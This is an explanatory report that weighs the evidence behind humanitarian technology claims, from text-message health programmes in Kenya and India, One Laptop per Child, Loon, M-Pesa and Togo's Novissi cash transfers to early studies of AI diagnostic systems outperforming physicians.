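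The median sample was 328 people, though one study with more than 20,000 raised the mean to 761. Small samples make estimates noisy. The noise is as likely to understate an effect as to exaggerate it, but acting only on successful trials favours the exaggerated estimates. Suppose half of all patients take their pills properly, and messages would truly raise that to 54%. In a trial with 164 people in each group, the gap has to reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant, so any significant gain will be at least nearly three times too large. A ministry that scales up only the successful programmes should expect smaller gains than their trials reported.

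Many of the researchers also recruited whoever attended a clinic during a certain period. These people already came to clinics, but a national programme also has to serve people who don't.

The median programme ran for 17 weeks before researchers measured its results, and only 12 of the 147 evaluations measured anything later. FHI 360 worries about novelty, since people who pay attention to a message in the first month may ignore it by the tenth.

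Only 16% of the evaluations gave any information about cost, even though FHI 360 counted generously. Some listed cost-effectiveness as a keyword but gave no costs. This makes mobile health look better than it should, because readers will tend to assume it costs only the price of a text, which leaves out the software and the people who deal with the replies.

FHI 360's example is a trial with 90 HIV patients in Cameroon. Half of them received four texts a week for four weeks, and 64.4% of those kept to their treatment, against 44.2% of the others. The gap is 20 points, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 41. The patients' most common reasons for missing pills were coming home late, working outdoors and the clinic running out of drugs, with forgetting in fourth place. Texts can help patients who forget, and perhaps those who travel without their pills,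 but not those whose clinic has run out.

### A weekly "How are you?" in Kenya

WelTel Kenya1, the Kenyan trial that encouraged so many people, was much better than this. Lester and colleagues recruited 538 adults who were starting HIV treatment at three clinics in 2007 and 2008 and followed them for a year. They randomly assigned 273 of them to receive a text every Monday that asked "Mambo?", Kiswahili for "How are you?". Patients had 48 hours to answer "Sawa" (fine) or "Shida" (a problem). A nurse or clinical officer phoned anyone who reported a problem or didn't answer.

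After a year, 62% of patients who received texts and 50% of those who did not had reported taking more than 95% of their pills at both check-ups. Blood tests showed that treatment had suppressed the virus in 57% of the patients who received texts and 48% of the others. A clinic would have to text 11 people for a year to suppress the virus in one more person (95% confidence interval 6 to 227).

These figures come from an intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers count every participant in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the service. Counting only those who answered their texts would make the comparison unfair, because people who answer texts are probably also better at taking pills. The method doesn't specify how to count people who disappear. Lester and colleagues counted them as failures, which is reasonable because a patient who has left the clinic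 may well have stopped treatment.

Among patients who answered the question about pills at both check-ups, adherence was 91% in both groups. The whole 12-point gain arose because more of the texted patients had complete answers, 185 out of 273 against 145 out of 265. The texts may have kept people in care, or they may only have made it easier for clinics to get answers from people they texted every week. The result for viral suppression is more reliable because it doesn't depend on patients' own reports. Among those who had the blood test, the texted patients still did better, by 75% to 66%, but the result just missed statistical significance after Lester and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups at the start.

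They put the cost of the texts at about 20 cents per patient per month, but their estimate of the work involved looks too low. They wrote that one nurse could look after 1,000 patients and expect to phone only 33 a week, based on the share who reported a problem. But staff also had to phone patients who didn't reply, which happened 32% of the time and would add about 315 calls a week.

aidsmap's *Mobile phone messages improve adherence and HIV control in Kenyan trial*, a report from an HIV news service, gives a fuller price. Two commentators in the Lancet, Jeffrey Stringer and Benjamin Chi, thought that a national service would cost about $2.6 million, or 1% of Kenya's treatment budget. That comes to nearly $9 per patient per year, against $2.40 for the texts alone. If the trial's effect had held nationally, each additional person with a suppressed virus would have cost about $100 a year,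 which would have been an excellent buy.

### Why the gain didn't carry over

Two larger Kenyan trials then tested WelTel on other patients. *Effect of an Interactive Text-messaging Service on Patient Retention*, by van der Kop, Muhula and colleagues, reports on one of them, a trial of 700 people in their first year of HIV care at two clinics in Nairobi's informal settlements. After a year, 79% of those who got the texts were still in care, compared with 81% of those who didn't. The weekly messages and calls also caused a domestic dispute when one participant's partner became suspicious of them.

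Nordberg, van der Kop and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of an interactive weekly text-messaging intervention on retention*, followed 600 pregnant women with HIV at six clinics in western Kenya. Eighteen months after giving birth, 70.2% of the women who received the texts and 68.8% of those who did not were still in care.

Neither trial used viral suppression as its main measure, so neither overturns the best result from 2010. But both measured whether patients stayed in touch with their clinics, and the earlier gain in adherence had depended entirely on that contact.

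The most likely explanation is that ordinary care had improved. When Nordberg and colleagues planned their trial, they expected only 30% of the women without texts to remain in care, but more than twice as many did. By then Kenyan clinics offered simpler treatment and had merged HIV care with general maternity care. Staff phoned women who missed an appointment and went to look for those who still didn't come. Health workers were also calling and messaging patients in both groups, sometimes from their own phones. Clinics had already adopted the useful part of the idea, contacting patients, so a special service added little or nothing.

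Patients gained from this, and the 2010 trial may have helped to bring it about. But it means that a measured benefit may not last. The forecast figure of 26,354 people was an estimate of what text messages would add to Kenyan clinics as they were in 2008.

The pregnant women may also have grown used to the messages. They left 51% unanswered, compared with 32% in the first trial, and received them for much longer, up to two years after giving birth.

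Other trials with pregnant women and new mothers show a similar pattern. Nordberg and colleagues cite an early trial in Kenya and one in Mozambique in which texts increased HIV testing of babies, and two later Kenyan trials in which they didn't. In two more Kenyan trials, with 824 and 1,331 women, texts had no effect on how many stayed in care.

Patel, Kessler and colleagues (2017), in *Economic evaluation of mobile phone text message interventions to improve adherence*, called the lack of such services at scale "a lost opportunity for global health". The loss now looks small in Kenya, but Nordberg and colleagues point out that it could be real in countries whose clinics don't follow up missing patients. Researchers are still testing WelTel on small groups. For example, Menacho Alvirio, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of an Interactive Text‐Messaging Intervention on Retention in HIV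 Care*, enrolled 208 men at one hospital in Lima.

### Kilkari, a programme that already had millions of listeners

Advice to new mothers looked more promising than reminders to HIV patients. The World Health Organization commissioned a review of mobile health for mothers and children, which Lee, Nurmatov and colleagues published in 2016. They found the research generally poor, with only two of the included studies at low risk of bias and none on cost-effectiveness. But contact by phone increased breastfeeding in small trials in Nigeria, China and Kenya. For exclusive breastfeeding up to six months, the pooled odds ratio was 2.57, which means that phone contact multiplied the odds (mothers who do it divided by mothers who don't) by 2.57. In a place where 10% of mothers do it, that would raise the share to about 22%.

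India's Kilkari was by then the largest programme of this type in the world. It makes a weekly recorded call, in the voice of a fictional Dr Anita, from the middle of pregnancy until the child's first birthday. The 72 calls last 77 seconds on average. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, tested the service in the state of Bihar in 2012 and 2013, redesigned it, and expanded it with the health ministry to 13 states and more than 10 million subscribers.

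LeFevre, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, describe the first randomised trial of such a programme at scale. They worked in four districts of Madhya Pradesh that Kilkari hadn't reached yet. Their staff went from house to house to find women who were four to seven months pregnant and had access to a phone during the day. They enrolled 5,095 women and randomly assigned 2,695 of them to receive the calls. They designed the trial to detect a gain of five percentage points. When the children were a year old, they interviewed 4,423 of the mothers.

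| Outcome | Calls | No calls | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive breastfeeding for six months | 10.8% | 10.4% | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.23) |
| Breastfeeding immediately after birth | 68.3% | 71.7% | 0.96 (0.92 to 1.00) |
| Modern reversible contraception since the birth | 33.7% | 30.0% | 1.12 (1.03 to 1.21) |
| Sterilisation of either partner since the birth | 12.9% | 14.9% | 0.85 (0.74 to 0.97) |
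| Any family planning at the time of the interview | 69.1% | 69.7% | 0.98 (0.95 to 1.02) |
| Vaccines due at 10 weeks | 74.8% | 72.0% | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.07) |
| Full vaccination at 12 months | 41.7% | 40.5% | 1.02 (0.95 to 1.10) |

The calls had no significant effect on exclusive breastfeeding, the main outcome. The relative risk was 1.04, meaning that mothers who got the calls were 4% more likely to breastfeed exclusively. The interval for the effect runs from about 1.2 percentage points worse than no calls to 2.4 points better. This rules out the five-point gain the trial was designed to detect, and a rise to anything near 23% is far outside the range.

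Use of reversible contraception (mostly condoms and pills) rose by 3.7 points, but sterilisation fell by two points and the share of couples using any family planning didn't change. The calls seem to have moved some couples from one method to another. Couples who want another child later may be better off with a reversible method, but condoms fail more often than sterilisation, so it isn't clear that the shift improved anyone's health.

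Some of these differences may be due to chance. LeFevre and colleagues compared the two groups on some 130 measures of behaviour and knowledge. At the usual threshold, about six would look significant even if the calls had no effect, and nine did. One of the nine, immediate breastfeeding, was less common in the group that received the calls. The gain in vaccines at 10 weeks only just reached the threshold and had faded by the later doses. The contraception result is more credible because it passed the threshold comfortably and LeFevre and colleagues had named it as an outcome in their published plan.

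### Lost SIM cards and unheard advice

Many of the women in the trial stopped getting calls. Between the first and last interviews, 44% of the participants changed their SIM card, and the bankruptcy of a large phone company also disrupted deliveries. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all these women as if they had received the whole service. This may understate Kilkari's effect on women who received all the calls, but a ministry also pays for calls to dead numbers and needs to know what the service achieves with these losses included.

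LeFevre and colleagues also estimated the effect of the calls on women whose phones played at least half of the relevant advice, using the lottery to keep the comparison fair. For exclusive breastfeeding the relative risk was 1.10, but the interval, from 0.67 to 1.81, is too wide to say much about listeners. They also report that use of reversible contraception was 15.8 points higher among the poorest listeners than among poor women who hadn't listened. This figure is less trustworthy because the lottery decided who got the calls but not who listened to them, and people who listen may differ in other ways.

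In ordinary use the programme reaches a smaller share of pregnant women than the trial did. About half of the pregnant women the researchers found were eligible, whereas Kilkari's enrolment, which relies on government registers, covers 21% of pregnant women across its 13 states. If the gain of 3.7 points applied to those 21%, it would amount to about 0.8 points among all pregnant women. The poorest families were also the hardest to reach, and the system, which redials up to nine times a week, needed an average of seven attempts to get through to them, compared with four for better-off families.

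The advice often failed to persuade even those who heard it. Scott, Ummer and colleagues (2021), in *Another voice in the crowd*, interviewed 29 women from the trial whose phones had played a good share of the calls, along with many of their husbands and relatives. Most families give babies water and *ghutti*, a tonic that may contain ground dates or almonds. They agreed with Dr Anita that a baby should have only breast milk but went on giving ghutti, because they took the advice to be about nourishment and didn't think of ghutti as food. Listeners remembered what fitted their habits and overlooked the rest. A recording can't detect a misunderstanding or answer a question, which is one reason people now hope chatbots will do better.

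The interviews may also explain the rise in condom use. When a woman had no phone of her own, her husband often took the call, and couples rarely discussed what they had heard. Breastfeeding advice is mostly wasted if only the husband hears it, but he can act on advice about condoms himself.

The same misunderstanding had probably affected the statistics. The trial's planners started from a government survey that put exclusive breastfeeding in Madhya Pradesh at 58%. LeFevre and colleagues' interviewers also asked each mother whether her baby had ever had water, honey, ghutti or other milk in the first six months, and by that measure only about one in ten had breastfed exclusively. Evaluators who use the easier question may record agreement with the advice and miss what families do. Lee and colleagues describe a clearer case, a trial in Iran in which women who got text reminders said they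 took more of their iron supplements but had no more iron in their blood.

### When a small effect is worth paying for

A small effect can still be good value if it costs almost nothing. If Kilkari cost $1 for each woman enrolled (an invented figure), a gain of 3.7 percentage points would mean 3.7 more couples using reversible contraception per 100 enrolments, at about $27 each. The ends of the 95% interval give costs of about $16 and $110. At $10 per woman, all these costs would be ten times higher. With 10 million subscribers, the same gain would mean 370,000 more couples using contraception. Few clinics could match that, and a health minister would be right to take it seriously even though the gain is hard to see in any one village.

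The breastfeeding result is harder to judge. The measured gain was 0.36 percentage points, or 36,000 more babies in 10 million. A trial would need about 115,000 women in each group to detect a gain that small reliably. A service's effect can therefore be too small for any practical trial to confirm but still large enough to justify a tiny price. But the same data are compatible with slight harm, and supporters could make this argument for any cheap programme that had failed its trial. The argument should carry more weight when there is another reason to expect an effect, such as a clear gain in an earlier step like knowledge, but here the interviews suggest the opposite.

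Calculating Kilkari's value for money also requires its actual cost. In the trial plan, *Are stage-based health information messages effective and good value for money*, LeFevre, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) planned to calculate the programme's cost per DALY averted. The 2022 paper reports the effects but not the cost per woman, and lists the lack of evidence on value for money as one reason the future of such programmes is uncertain.

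### Messages with people behind them

*Impact of mHealth interventions on maternal, newborn, and child health* (Knop, Nagashima-Hayashi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 131 articles. Its conclusions are more hopeful than those of the Kilkari trial, which came out six weeks after the review's cut-off date. Knop and colleagues judged 62% of the articles to be at moderate or high risk of bias, and the results varied too much to average. They concluded that mobile health can increase attendance at antenatal clinics and help children get their vaccines on time. In a Zimbabwean trial, for example, 94.7% of babies whose mothers received text reminders had their 14-week vaccines, compared with 75% of the others. The findings on births in health facilities and on infant feeding conflicted.

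Reminders probably work better than advice because they are easier to act on. A mother who gets a text about a vaccine usually wants the vaccine already, but giving up ghutti means going against her mother-in-law.

The phone programmes that did change how mothers fed their babies often included contact with a person as well. Knop and colleagues describe three successful trials. One in Nigeria combined texts with breastfeeding classes, songs and dramas, one in Bangladesh had trained nurses contact mothers every two weeks, and one in Iran added education sessions and booklets. These trials provide little evidence of what a recorded call can do without the classes or the nurses.

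BBC Media Action designed Kilkari, a service of automatic calls, alongside Mobile Kunji, a set of recordings and printed cards that health workers used when they visited families. Scott and colleagues report evidence that Mobile Kunji improved several health behaviours, but only the automatic calls went national. Calls are far easier to expand than visits because a programme can phone 10 million people by computer without hiring more health workers. The national programme may therefore have expanded the calls without the visits that improved health behaviours.

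The best evidence that mobile health can save lives comes from a trial of 2,550 pregnant women in Zanzibar. Women in the phone group got text messages, a midwife's number and prepaid credit to call her. According to Hall and colleagues, 60% of them gave birth with a skilled attendant, compared with 47% of the other women. Lee and colleagues report that the odds of a baby dying around the time of birth were half as high in the phone group (confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.27 to 0.93). The trial was the only study in their review that showed an improvement in illness or death. The gain is large and plausible, but it came from a trial of moderate quality on one group of islands, and a country that copied it would need enough midwives to take the calls.

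No national programme has shown a comparable gain in a randomised trial. The strongest candidate for success at national scale is Cam e-Warn, which Cambodia set up after the SARS epidemic of 2003 and which doesn't send messages to patients. About 1,200 health staff across the country use it to report cases of 12 diseases by text, and when the number of cases passes a threshold, a response team goes to the area. Hall and colleagues write that since 2008 the system has detected several outbreaks, including one of acute watery diarrhoea, a major cause of death in children. These detections don't show how many children were saved, which depends on how fast the team arrives and what it brings.

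## Other flagship projects: laptops, internet balloons, mobile money and aid targeted by algorithm

People often judge a new claim of humanitarian benefit by an older project they remember. They will expect a lot from the next invention for the poor if they remember M-Pesa, the Kenyan service for sending money by phone, and very little if they remember One Laptop per Child. They could judge more fairly if they knew how such projects usually turn out. Drones and health messages are only two kinds of project, so this section adds four other famous ones.

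### A laptop for every pupil

Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, announced the non-profit One Laptop per Child in 2005. It designed a cheap, sturdy laptop and urged governments to buy one for every schoolchild, believing that children with their own computers would teach themselves a great deal. More than 40 countries tried the programme, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child*, a summary by researchers who tested it.

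The best test comes from Peru. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial in 318 rural primary schools. The schools that received laptops went from about one computer for every eight pupils to more than one per pupil, and children used computers much more at school and at home. But after 15 months the trial found no effect on maths or language scores. Measuring only the number of laptops or hours of use would have made the programme look like a success.

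Supporters could reply that 15 months is too short for a new way of learning to show up in tests. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the long run*, answered this with ten years of school records from 531 schools. Schools with laptops did no better academically over that time, and there was some evidence that their pupils moved up through the grades more slowly. The pupils themselves were no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to enrol at university. (A 2024 draft, *Laptops in the Long-Run*, had reported that the laptops significantly reduced school completion. The published version doesn't find this, so people who cite the study as proof of serious harm are out of date.)

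The laptops most likely failed because they didn't change the teaching. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, a Cato Institute brief based on the long-run study, reports that when technology has raised results in developing countries, the gains often came from structured programmes, such as after-school sessions with extra teaching time and guided learning. VoxDev's summary also lists studies of other school technology that found no effect, and some that found harm.

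### Balloons for the last billion

Google began developing Loon in 2011 and unveiled it in 2013. It planned to float balloons the length of tennis courts in the stratosphere, carrying solar-powered networking gear above places where phone masts were too expensive or dangerous to build. Astro Teller, who runs X, Google's laboratory for risky projects, wrote in *Loon's Final Flight* (Teller, 2021) that the aim was to bring affordable internet access "not just to the next billion, but to the last billion".

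Much of Loon's engineering worked. The team learned to steer balloons precisely in the stratosphere and to link them into a network. Loon provided internet access in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017 and in Peru after a major earthquake, according to Business Recorder (2021). Google's parent company, Alphabet, shut Loon down in January 2021. In a statement published by 9to5Google (2021), Loon's chief executive said the company hadn't found a way to lower its costs enough for a sustainable business. Dave (2021) reported for Reuters that wireless carriers, the intended buyers, had also doubted that the idea was technically and politically workable.

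So Loon failed on reach. This was always likely because the last billion, as the chief executive described them, live in places that are too remote to serve or where existing technology costs more than ordinary people can pay. The people Loon most wanted to help were therefore the least able to cover its costs. A government or donor could have paid for the service, as governments do for medical drones, but it would have had to judge balloons better value than the alternatives.

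Loon's disaster work may have been its most valuable, because people cut off after a hurricane badly need to call for help. Measuring that benefit would require knowing how many of them got through only because of the balloons, since satellite phones and repaired masts would have connected some of them anyway. Teller called the balloons a "successful experiment", which is fair if he meant that they flew successfully.

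### M-Pesa and the 194,000 households

M-Pesa began with a British government award of £1 million to the phone company Vodafone. It was meant to provide small loans by phone, but after the launch in March 2007 most customers turned out to want to send money. A customer hands cash to a local agent, who credits it to the customer's phone account. The customer sends the money by text message, and the recipient collects cash from another agent. By the mid-2010s, at least one person in 96% of Kenyan households used mobile money, and the country had 110,000 agents and about 2,700 cash machines.

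In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, Suri and Jack (2016) tested whether M-Pesa reduced poverty. They surveyed 3,000 households in 2008 and resurveyed them until 2014. People who choose to use M-Pesa may differ from those who don't, so they compared households in the same small area by their access to the service. They measured access by the number of agents that had opened within a kilometre of each home between 2008 and 2010, which was zero for 55% of households.

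By 2014, each extra agent nearby went with a 0.7-point lower chance of living on less than $1.25 a day. The effect was about twice as large for households headed by women. Among those, having six new agents nearby instead of none lowered extreme poverty by 9.2 percentage points, from a base of 43.3%. Suri and Jack then multiplied their estimates by the average growth in agents and the number of households in the country. This gave the famous result that mobile money had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of the total, out of extreme poverty. (The article also says that Kenya had five million households, which would make the share nearly 4%. The 2% figure implies 9.7 million, which is closer to the census.)

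If that number is as uncertain as the 0.7-point estimate, the true figure could be anywhere from about 85,000 to 300,000. The gain also looks narrower when measured as growth in each household's spending since 2008, because spending rose faster near new agents only in households headed by women. In households headed by men, it rose slightly more slowly, if anything. That may be too strict a test, because M-Pesa was already a year old in 2008. By 2014, 35% of the households outside Nairobi had dropped out of the survey, and the researchers had stopped surveying Nairobi altogether. The poverty result held when Suri and Jack repeated the analysis in places where fewer households had dropped out, and again when they used weights to correct for the losses.

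Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019), in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development*, reject the finding altogether. They object that there was no control group, and that agents prefer richer areas, so wealth may have attracted agents rather than resulted from them. This is too harsh, because households with few new agents nearby served as the comparison, and the original researchers compared neighbours rather than rich regions with poor ones. They also checked that the early spread of agents was unrelated to households' earlier spending on food. Still, agents were not placed at random, and they may have chosen locations using local knowledge that the survey missed.

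Bateman and colleagues also argue that Suri and Jack ignored business failure. Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa helped 185,000 women move from farming into business or retail, but nearly 46% of small Kenyan businesses close within a year. However, the study's main outcome was household spending in 2014. Businesses that had failed by then would have lowered average spending, so the estimate already reflects many of the failures.

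Their point about displacement is better. A new vegetable stall may take its customers from a neighbour's, making the new trader richer and the neighbour poorer. Comparing the two then shows a gain even if the area as a whole gained nothing. Debt matters too. By 2019 Kenyans had more than 15 million accounts with M-Shwari, a savings and loan service that runs on M-Pesa, and Bateman and colleagues describe people borrowing on their phones to gamble. If the effects of later services such as M-Shwari should count as effects of M-Pesa, as Suri and Jack say, then the debts should count as well.

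Bateman and colleagues also suggest that the researchers may have produced the result their sponsors wanted, because the Gates Foundation and another promoter of financial technology paid for the work. They offer no evidence of this beyond the funding.

A randomised trial that introduced mobile money to rural villages in Mozambique gives better support. J-PAL's *Digital financial services to improve formalized access and inclusion*, a review from a network of researchers who run such trials, reports that household spending rose by 35.2% in the first year and 24.3% in the second. Migration out of the villages rose by 14.5 percentage points. *Is mobile money changing rural Africa*, the paper on the trial, found that farming and farm investment fell, while families received more money from relatives and coped better with floods. PEDL, a research programme on private enterprise in poor countries,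 reports that studies in Bangladesh, Tanzania and Uganda also found that mobile money helps households through bad times. M-Pesa therefore probably did reduce poverty in Kenya, though the figure of 194,000 is not reliable.

### Cash for the poorest phone users in Togo

When lockdowns stopped many Togolese from working in April 2020, the government launched Novissi, a programme that paid people through mobile money. The government had no register of poor people, and its last census dated from 2011. It first paid informal workers around the capital, then worked with the charity GiveDirectly to extend the payments to the countryside, where it could afford to pay only 29% of those who registered.

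Aiken, Bellue and colleagues designed the method for choosing aid recipients, described in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). Software first estimated wealth across Togo from satellite images to identify the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest districts. Researchers then surveyed 8,915 phone users by phone about their living conditions and matched the answers to records of their phone use. A machine-learning program found which patterns of phone use went with poverty and used them to score other subscribers. Subscribers in those 100 cantons qualified if the program estimated that they lived on less than $1.25 a day.

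Several methods were tested on the survey to see how many of the poorest 29% each would have reached. Out of every 100 such people, the phone method would have reached 47 and random choice 30. Paying everyone in the poorest cantons would have reached 33, and paying everyone in the poorest prefectures, which are larger districts, 39. Novissi's original rule for informal workers would have reached 22. The phone method would therefore have reached eight more people in every 100 than the best geographic option.

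More than half of the payments would still have gone to people outside the poorest 29%. But most of those recipients would also have been poor, because 76% of the people surveyed lived on less than $1.90 a day. The survey measured poverty indirectly, with a formula based on things like belongings, because a phone survey can't record a family's full spending.

In a simulated national programme, the phone method found 50 of every 100. Simply paying farm workers found 52. A proxy means test, which estimates a family's spending from an interview about its home and belongings, found 63 at best, but it needed a national register that Togo didn't have. The phone method was useful because it was quick and the better data were missing. When the model and phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments that went to the right people fell by 10 to 14%, which removed most of the method's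 advantage over choosing by district.

Most people who missed out did so before the algorithm scored anyone. Payment required being on the voter roll, which included about 87% of adults. In the eligible cantons, roughly 40% of voters tried to register by phone, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. The algorithm correctly identified 47% of the poorest phone users overall, and 61% of the poorest who had registered. If the poorest people signed up as often as everyone else, the programme reached about 12% to 15% of them in the places it served. Some of those it missed had SIM cards too new to have a score.

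In rural Togo, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. A woman without one could register on a borrowed phone if she had her own SIM card, but she had to know this and find someone willing to lend a phone. The researchers found that the algorithm did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. They checked only households with working phone numbers, so they couldn't detect the larger exclusion caused by not having a phone.

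A separate randomised trial, reported in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023), compared people who received five monthly payments, about $70 in all, with people whose payments came later. The payments raised an index of welfare by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about 52nd place out of 100, counting from the worst off. Food security and mental health improved by similar amounts. These gains were small, as were the payments, and they came from the cash. The algorithm contributed only through its effect on who received it.

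The researchers could not detect the same gains from phone records alone. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is hard. It compares predictions from phone data with survey answers in four countries, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). For household wealth, the result was 0.59 in Togo but only 0.20 in Afghanistan, where the sample was small and came from one rural province. For food security, it was never above 0.17. Phone records can help find people who have been poor for years, but they are nearly useless for finding people who have just gone hungry, which matters more in an emergency.

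*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, a 2025 study that used data from Bangladesh and Togo, found that proxy means tests were more accurate than targeting by phone data, but that phone targeting was better value when the budget was small compared with the number of households to screen. It estimated that phone targeting would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

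| Project | Claim | Best test | Size of effect | Cause of shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Laptop per Child | Children with their own laptops will learn more | Randomised trial in Peru, with a ten-year follow-up | No measurable gain in learning, school completion or university enrolment | Probably no change in teaching |
| Loon | Affordable internet for the "last billion" | Whether carriers would pay for it | Temporary service after disasters | Cost, and carriers' doubts |
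| M-Pesa | Mobile money lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of extreme poverty | Comparison of households by nearby agents; randomised trial in Mozambique | Perhaps 85,000 to 300,000 households; spending up 24% to 35% in Mozambique | Displaced businesses and debt may offset some of the gain |
| Novissi | Phone data can find the poorest people quickly | Check against a survey; randomised trial of the payments | 47 of the poorest 100 found, against 39 by prefecture; welfare up 0.06 standard deviations | Missing phones, failed registrations, weak predictions |

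### Starting from how similar claims fared

The reference-class method turns a record like this into a forecast. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in the 1970s, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later used it to predict the cost of railways and bridges. A forecaster starts with how similar projects turned out, then adjusts for what is special about the new one. Most people start instead with the details of the plan, which nearly always look good.

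In an invented example, a charity wants to give every pupil in a country a tablet and says that test scores will rise. Of 20 similar schemes tested in trials, four raised scores, so the starting estimate is 20%. The charity's plan includes daily guided sessions, which three of the four successful schemes had, but so did four of the 16 that failed. Guided sessions were three times as common among the successes (75% against 25%), so the odds of success rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. A direct count gives the same answer, since three of the seven schemes with guided sessions worked. The charity's enthusiasm shouldn't change the estimate, because the failed schemes had enthusiastic founders too.

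The claimed size of the benefit needs discounting in the same way. If the successful schemes typically achieved half of what they promised, the expected gain is about a fifth of the charity's figure.

Loon, M-Pesa, Novissi and the laptops can't provide a starting estimate like that. If M-Pesa and Novissi count as successes and the other two as failures, the success rate is 50%, but with four cases the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 93%. Counting Novissi as a success is also debatable, since it did better than the feasible alternatives but still missed most of the people it was for. The outcomes can't be averaged either, because they are measured in different units, such as test scores and internet connections.

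The answer also depends on the class in which M-Pesa is placed, which might be inventions for the poor in general or financial services for the poor, whose record includes microcredit. In 1998 Mark Pitt and Shahidur Khandker reported large benefits from small loans to women in Bangladesh, and their study helped to spread microcredit around the world. Later researchers largely discredited the study, and a series of randomised trials found that microcredit had very limited economic effects. Bateman and colleagues think the claims for M-Pesa are going the same way. Microcredit is a good reason to be suspicious of a single celebrated study, but lending people money is different from letting their relatives send it, and a randomised trial of mobile money had favourable results.

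### Why famous cases mislead

The four projects are also a biased sample because they are famous. M-Pesa is well known because it succeeded on a scale that few services reach. By the end of 2015 there were 271 mobile money services in 93 countries, and only about a third of their 411 million registered accounts were active. Two large operators in South Africa had just closed their services, citing high costs and the number of people who already had bank accounts. A forecast for a new service in 2015 based on M-Pesa alone would usually have been far too optimistic. Togo is also an unusually favorable case, with the most accurate predictions of the four countries in the 2026 study.

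This is selection bias, a distortion that arises because the cases people see differ from the ones they don't. It can also work in the other direction. One Laptop per Child is famous partly because it promised so much and failed so clearly, while a programme that raised reading scores a little would not become well known.

Publication bias is a related problem. Journals and researchers prefer striking results, so studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Suppose that 100 projects go to trial and only ten work. The trials detect eight of those, and by chance two useless projects also look effective. If all ten positive results are published, but only a fifth of the 90 others are, readers will see 28 studies, of which 36% report success, although only 10% of the projects work. The Peruvian laptop studies were published anyway, perhaps because the programme was too well known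 for journals to ignore.

A company that runs out of money before it has many users has little reason to pay for a trial, so some early failures are never studied and evaluations mostly cover the projects that survive. FHI 360 counted 147 mobile health evaluations, a much larger set than the four flagships, but nearly all of them tested pilots.

A trustworthy success rate would need a list of projects drawn up before their results were known. A funder could publish what happened to every grant it made in a given year, including those that failed. Trial registries make a similar count possible for research. The team that tested the Novissi payments registered its plan in advance with the American Economic Association, so anyone could have noticed if the results had never appeared.

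## AI systems in clinics, classrooms and laboratories: what they can do and what people gain

AI systems are too new to have a success rate of that kind. Most of the studies that people cite date from 2025 or 2026, and companies have already replaced many of the models in them. Claims about AI tend to treat three achievements as one, but the evidence can still be sorted by which of them it shows. A model can score well on a test, the people who use it can do better work, or patients or pupils can end up better off. A humanitarian argument needs evidence of the last.

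AI systems tend to help patients less than their test results suggest. Suppose a clinic's doctors see 1,000 patients and misdiagnose 400, and an AI system would have diagnosed 200 of those 400 correctly. The doctors consult it for half of their patients, so it can correct 100 mistakes, and they accept its answer in 60 of those cases. The new diagnosis leads to better treatment for 15 of the 60 patients, but 12 of the 15 would have recovered anyway. A system that beat the doctors by 20 percentage points in testing has then helped three patients in every thousand. That could still be worthwhile if the system costs little.

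### Simulated patients

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has some of the most striking test scores in medicine. It coordinates language models from several companies, including OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, on a single case. Microsoft AI built the system and also designed and ran the test that produced the scores.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the first paper on the system, describes how Microsoft's researchers built the test by turning 304 teaching cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or machine being tested decides which questions to ask, which medical tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model called the Gatekeeper has the whole case and gives out information on request. This is much closer to a doctor's job than a multiple-choice exam, where the question contains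 all the relevant facts.

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed 85.5% of the cases, compared with 20% for 21 experienced physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the comparison was artificial, partly because the physicians couldn't use textbooks. Their objection was right, but it explained only a modest part of the gap. In a new version of the study, published in the journal Science in October 2026, some physicians had textbooks and online references. These physicians scored 36%, against 22% for physicians without them and 83% for MAI-DxO, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

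The journal's cases are unusual, so the results on a separate set of ordinary emergency department cases may be more useful. On those, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Both tests compared the system with doctors working alone, whereas a hospital doctor with a baffling patient would call a specialist.

In another study, published in Science in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested OpenAI's o1 model on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases, and it did better than physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lung who got worse after treatment. The doctors suspected that the medication wasn't working. The model picked out a history of lupus in the records. Lupus can inflame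 the heart, and this inflammation was the true cause. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, recommends such models only as an adjunct for now, pending studies that follow patients forward in time.

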